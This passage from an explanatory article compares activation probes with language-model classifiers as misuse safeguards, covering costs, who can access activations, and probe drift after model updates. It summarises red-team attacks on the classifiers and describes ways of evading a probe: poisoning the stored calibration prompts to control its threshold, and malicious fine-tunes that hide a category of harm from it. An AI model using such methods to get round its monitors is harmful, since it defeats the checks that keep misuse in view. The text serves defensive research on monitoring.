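- It sampled vulnerability searches that its monitoring probes had picked out of real traffic. Opus 5's safeguards blocked far fewer of the searches in source code than Fable 5's did, and only slightly fewer of those in compiled programs.
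- It sampled cybersecurity conversations with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to select the purely defensive ones. Opus 5's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did.
- It collected examples of harmful cyber activity. Opus 5's classifiers flagged nearly as many as Fable 5's.

The first test's sample contains only conversations that probes flagged, so it can show how two systems treat those conversations but not how many similar ones the probes missed. The third test avoids this problem if Anthropic collected its examples another way, but the company does not explain where they came from.

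Anthropic also tested how well the safeguards resist attack. It gave an attacking language model up to 400 calls to the guarded model, told it when a request was blocked, and let it return to an earlier point to try something else. An automatic check determined whether the attacker had completed its task. The success rate was very low, about the same as for Fable 5.

Three outside companies also tried to get past the model's protections. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using prompts written specifically for that task. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and Gray Swan's automated attacker completed none with 150 attempts per task. These efforts were much smaller than the 1,736 hours of attacks on the weapons classifiers. They also tested all of the model's protections together, including its training to refuse, so they don't measure what the probe contributed.

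The same card reports that Opus 5 refused 0.09% of a set of harmless but sensitive requests through the API and 0.47% on Claude.ai. Anthropic ran this test without the real-time probes, so the figures measure only the model's own tendency to refuse, not the probes' false positive rate.

In September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes another wide safety margin, kept while the company works to make the classifiers more robust and reduce false positives. The safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Like Opus 5, Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

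Across these models, the number of false alarms has depended on both Anthropic's policy and the accuracy of its classifiers. Opus 5 interrupts defenders less than Fable 5 did, partly because Anthropic decided to allow a task it had previously blocked. A fall in blocked requests therefore does not necessarily mean that the classifier has improved.

### Google and OpenAI

Google has also deployed probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this deployment. Their error rates, given earlier, all come from test sets. They do not report what share of Gemini's live traffic the probes flag, so they give no figure to compare with Anthropic's 0.05%.

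OpenAI's first stage checks whether content is about biology, not whether it is harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues base their description of it on OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

Screening by topic simplifies the first decision, because it is usually easier to tell whether a text is about biology than whether it is dangerous. The provider can also change which biology questions it answers without retraining the first classifier.

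A topic filter that sends every biology conversation to the second stage, including harmless ones, would not necessarily cost more than Anthropic's design, because most of the exchanges that Anthropic's probe escalates are also cleared by the system. If 3% of a service's conversations were about biology, a perfect topic filter would escalate only that 3%, compared with the probe's 5.5%. On a service for scientists, where biology might account for half of all conversations, the filter would escalate half of them.

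The two approaches can also overlap. Anthropic says Fable 5's new classifiers trigger on topics such as cybersecurity and biology, but it also trains the cyber classifiers to distinguish dangerous tasks from routine ones. A topic filter could also be a probe, because OpenAI's design does not require the first stage to be a separate language model.

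## Who can use a probe, given that it needs the model's activations?

To run a probe, a company needs the host model's activations while the model handles a request, so it has to run the model itself or have help from whoever does. An API normally returns only the answer, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. A language-model classifier needs only the text of the conversation. Khatri and colleagues call external guard models the best option for anyone without access to a model's internals.

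| Party | Can it get the host model's activations? |
|---|---|
| Developer serving its own model | Yes |
| Company running an open-weight model | Yes, with suitable serving software |
| Cloud host | Yes for open-weight models that it serves; for closed models, only if the developer allows it |
| Customer using a closed model through an API | No |
| Outside auditor | Yes for open-weight models; for closed models, only if the developer allows it |

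### Companies that run the model

Anthropic and Google control the software that serves their models, so they can build probes into it. A company that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, is in nearly the same position. Researchers can use a single setting in Hugging Face's Transformers library to get every layer's output from a model. Tsatsos (2026) collected activations this way in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

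Live services usually run on faster software, such as vLLM. The researchers mentioned earlier had to run every conversation a second time because vLLM exposed only the last layer's activations. vLLM can now save activations from intermediate layers while the model runs, as documented in its *Hidden State Extraction*. Before that, users had to modify vLLM by hand, according to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by the makers of a rival tool.

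The feature writes the activations to files, which is convenient for training a probe but awkward for live screening. If a layer's vectors have 4,096 numbers, a 2,000-token conversation produces about 16 megabytes of activations for that layer, and a million such conversations a day would produce about 16 terabytes. A company screening live traffic would do better to put the probe inside the serving software.

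### Cloud hosts, API customers and auditors

A cloud company that serves an open-weight model through its own API has the weights, so it can run a probe on all its customers' traffic. Its customers can't run one unless the company shares the activations. vLLM lets a client request activations in an API call, but the operator controls the server's settings, and by default the server ignores any file location the client proposes. If a customer rents machines and runs the model on them, the customer has access to the activations instead of the cloud company.

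A customer who uses a closed model benefits from any probes the developer runs, but can't choose what they detect. For example, a probe that detects requests about weapons doesn't help a bank block requests for investment advice. In principle, the developer could train a probe on the bank's labelled examples and return only the probe's score, which would reveal much less about the model than the activations would.

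Probes could be useful to auditors because they need little training data. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on only 450 prompts. An auditor without access to the activations can still test a closed system by sending it requests, as the testers in Anthropic's bounty programme did, but can't check separately what a probe would have detected.

### Probing a substitute model

An API customer can run a smaller open model over the same conversation and probe that model instead. Engineers call this second model a sidecar. Running it removes most of the probe's cost advantage over a language-model classifier.

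The millionfold saving that McKenzie and colleagues estimated depends on the host model already running, so that its activations cost nothing extra. A sidecar runs only for the sake of the probe. With Llama-3.1-8B as the sidecar, the costs per token are:

sidecar: 2 × 8 billion = 16 billion FLOPs

linear probe on one layer: 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 FLOPs

A classifier fine-tuned from the same model also uses about 16 billion FLOPs per token, so the probe saves nothing.

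The sidecar can save some compute by stopping at the layer that the probe reads. If that is layer 12 of 32, the cost falls to about

12/32 × 16 billion = 6 billion FLOPs

But a developer could also fine-tune only the first 12 layers as a classifier, which would use the same amount of compute. Compared with a prompted classifier, a sidecar saves a little more compute because it doesn't have to generate a verdict.

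When the costs are equal, the fine-tuned classifier is probably the better choice, because in McKenzie and colleagues' tests the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate than a probe on the same model. A sidecar also has to process the host's answers if the company wants to check them, and its activations contain nothing about the host's internal state.

### Rakuten's filter for personal data

The best-documented deployment outside the large AI developers uses a sidecar to detect personal data rather than harmful requests. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, worked with Goodfire, which sells tools for examining models' internals, to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in English and Japanese messages to its AI agent. The cost and accuracy figures below are Goodfire's own claims, and outsiders can't check them because the real messages used in the tests are private.

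Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a page for prospective customers, says one of Rakuten's aims was to keep personal data from reaching outside model providers. A probe on the provider's model couldn't do this, because the provider would already have the message, so Rakuten needed a separate model in any case.

The technical account, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, describes three steps:

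1. Llama 3.1 8B processes the message in pieces of 128 tokens, each overlapping the next by 32.
2. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations from layer 12 into 32,768 features.
3. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, labels each token as one of four kinds of personal data or as none.

The autoencoder needs about 268 million FLOPs per token, less than 2% of what the full Llama model uses. The overlap adds more computation in a long message, where it makes the sidecar process about a third more tokens.

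Goodfire trained the system on synthetic messages to avoid using customers' data, then tested it on real ones. The probe on autoencoder features found more of the personal data in real messages than probes on raw activations. Goodfire did not expect this, because most earlier studies had found no advantage to using autoencoder features. The result may not apply to harmful requests. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports an AUROC of 0.838 for a probe on autoencoder features and 0.912 for one on raw activations, both on datasets left out of training.

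Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa as a text classifier. It was as accurate as the probe when a detection had to match the exact boundaries of the personal data, and more accurate when finding half of the tokens was enough. DeBERTa should also be cheaper to run because it is considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B.

Goodfire's advertised savings are relative to prompted language models. At similar accuracy, the probe cost a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, though the customer page gives the range as 15 to 500 times. Most of the saving probably comes from using an eight-billion-parameter model instead of a larger one, so a fine-tuned classifier of that size would save about as much.

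Goodfire also reports an F1 of 96% for the probe, compared with 51% for prompting the same Llama model. The comparison favours the probe because it had training examples and the prompted model did not. But the result still shows that a small model's activations can contain information that prompting does not extract.

Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is the better choice in some cases. Its main argument for a sidecar is that many probes can share one pass. Suppose a company could detect each topic with a separate half-billion-parameter classifier that uses one billion FLOPs per token. An 8B sidecar would use less compute than the combined classifiers for more than 16 topics, or more than about six if it stopped at layer 12. The argument is weaker if one classifier can cover several topics, as Llama Guard does with its list of categories.

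### Moving a probe to another model

A probe's weights fit the activations of only one model, but several teams have tried to translate between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses a linear map from model B's activations to model A's. If M is the fitted matrix and m a vector of constants, then

x_A ≈ M·x_B + m

Putting this into the formula for A's probe gives

w·x_A + b ≈ (Mᵀw)·x_B + (w·m + b)

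where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The result is an ordinary linear probe for B, with weights Mᵀw and constant w·m + b, so the translation adds nothing to the cost of running it.

In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a probe trained on a 70-million-parameter model worked about as well on a related 160-million-parameter model as a probe trained directly on the larger model. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports a more flexible map between models' activations, meant for models with different designs or numbers of layers. Applying the map takes about 0.06 ms.

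Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, translate each model's activations into a shared space and train the probes there. They built the space from four models, then connected a fifth, OLMo-2-7B, using only unlabelled text. Over nine tasks, the existing probes had a mean AUROC of 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the original four models. On biased text, however, the AUROC was only 0.853 on OLMo, while it was at least 0.956 on the other models. The method works only for compatible models. In a preliminary test that matched activations from the same text, candidate models scored either above 90% or below 5%, and the team kept only those above 90%.

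Translating a probe from one model to another doesn't help an API customer, because fitting the map requires activations from both models. A company that runs both models and has kept its labelled texts can retrain the probe instead. Translation is more useful when the original training data is missing or too dangerous to share, as a collection of detailed weapons questions might be.

### When the host model changes

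A company may also keep using an old probe after updating its model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested whether probes still work after such updates, using two open models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with adapters, which are small sets of added weights, lowered it that much in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a quantised model did so in 54%.

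For probes that detected harmful prompts, the median AUROC loss across all the updates was 0.024, but the median TPR at an FPR of 1% fell by 10 percentage points. Probes for personal data lost accuracy most often, and probes trained on the XSTest benchmark were the most stable.

Tsatsos also trained probes on XSTest and found that they lost almost no accuracy when moved from four base models, which have had no chat training, to the chat and reasoning models built from them. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. This agrees with Duan's result, but both come from the same benchmark, so it is weak evidence that other probes would stay accurate after a model update.

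Even when the AUROC stays about the same, the threshold may no longer be right. Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this at a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In 18 tests on public model updates, the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and at least halved in one. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

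This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the FPR from 1% to 15%. In a cascade, the provider would then pay to run the larger classifier on 15 times as many harmless prompts.

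The provider can fix this without new labels by scoring a saved set of harmless prompts with the updated model and moving the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them again. In Shire and Kim's tests, this brought the average FPR back to within 4% of its target.

The stored prompts need protection, though. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the tenth-highest score sets the threshold. An attacker who replaces ten of the prompts with harmful ones that score very high can therefore control the threshold. When Shire and Kim simulated this attack, the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

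Duan instead proposes using unlabelled text to fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones. It succeeded in all 111 cases that needed repair, but Shire and Kim point out that success meant recovering half of the lost AUROC. When they tried a similar map, the FPR missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test with one fitting method and in about half the tests with another, so a provider would still have to reset the threshold.

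An update can also be malicious, which matters to companies that download fine-tuned models from others. Shire and Kim built updates meant to hide one category of harm from the probe. They succeeded for one of the three categories they tried, in three of five runs. Testing the probe on labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed the change, but the AUROC and the estimated FPR did not.

A language-model classifier avoids these problems because it takes text as input, and it can guard several models at once, including models from different companies. But if the classifier is a prompted model that a company uses through an API, the supplier may update or withdraw it, and the company would have to test the replacement.

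### Changing the policy and explaining a flag

A company can change a prompted classifier's policy by editing the instructions and testing the new wording, but changing a probe's policy takes new labelled examples and a short training run. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes needed fewer examples to learn than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a probe for a new topic doesn't affect the others, whereas fine-tuning a shared classifier further may make it worse at its existing tasks.

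A language-model classifier can output an explanation that names the rule and the passage that breaks it, and a human reviewer can check both against the conversation. The explanation may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, but it gives the reviewer a starting point. A probe outputs only a score for the whole text or for each token. Per-token scores show the reviewer which text is suspicious, but not why.

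*When Benchmarks Lie* describes a way to get more from a probe that uses autoencoder features. Each feature's influence on the score is its value times its weight in the probe. Some of these weights reflect quirks of one training dataset, such as email formatting, so the method multiplies the influence by a third number, r:

r = the lowest value of (weight with one dataset left out) / (weight with all datasets)

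A feature that is useful only for recognising one dataset has an r near or below zero, so it drops down the list. This correction changed the order of the 20 most influential features for about 98% of prompts, so an uncorrected list would often have been misleading. Someone still has to interpret the features on the corrected list.

In a cascade, the larger classifier can write explanations for only the cases the system finally flags. At the flag rate in Anthropic's shadow deployment, that would be about 500 explanations per million requests.
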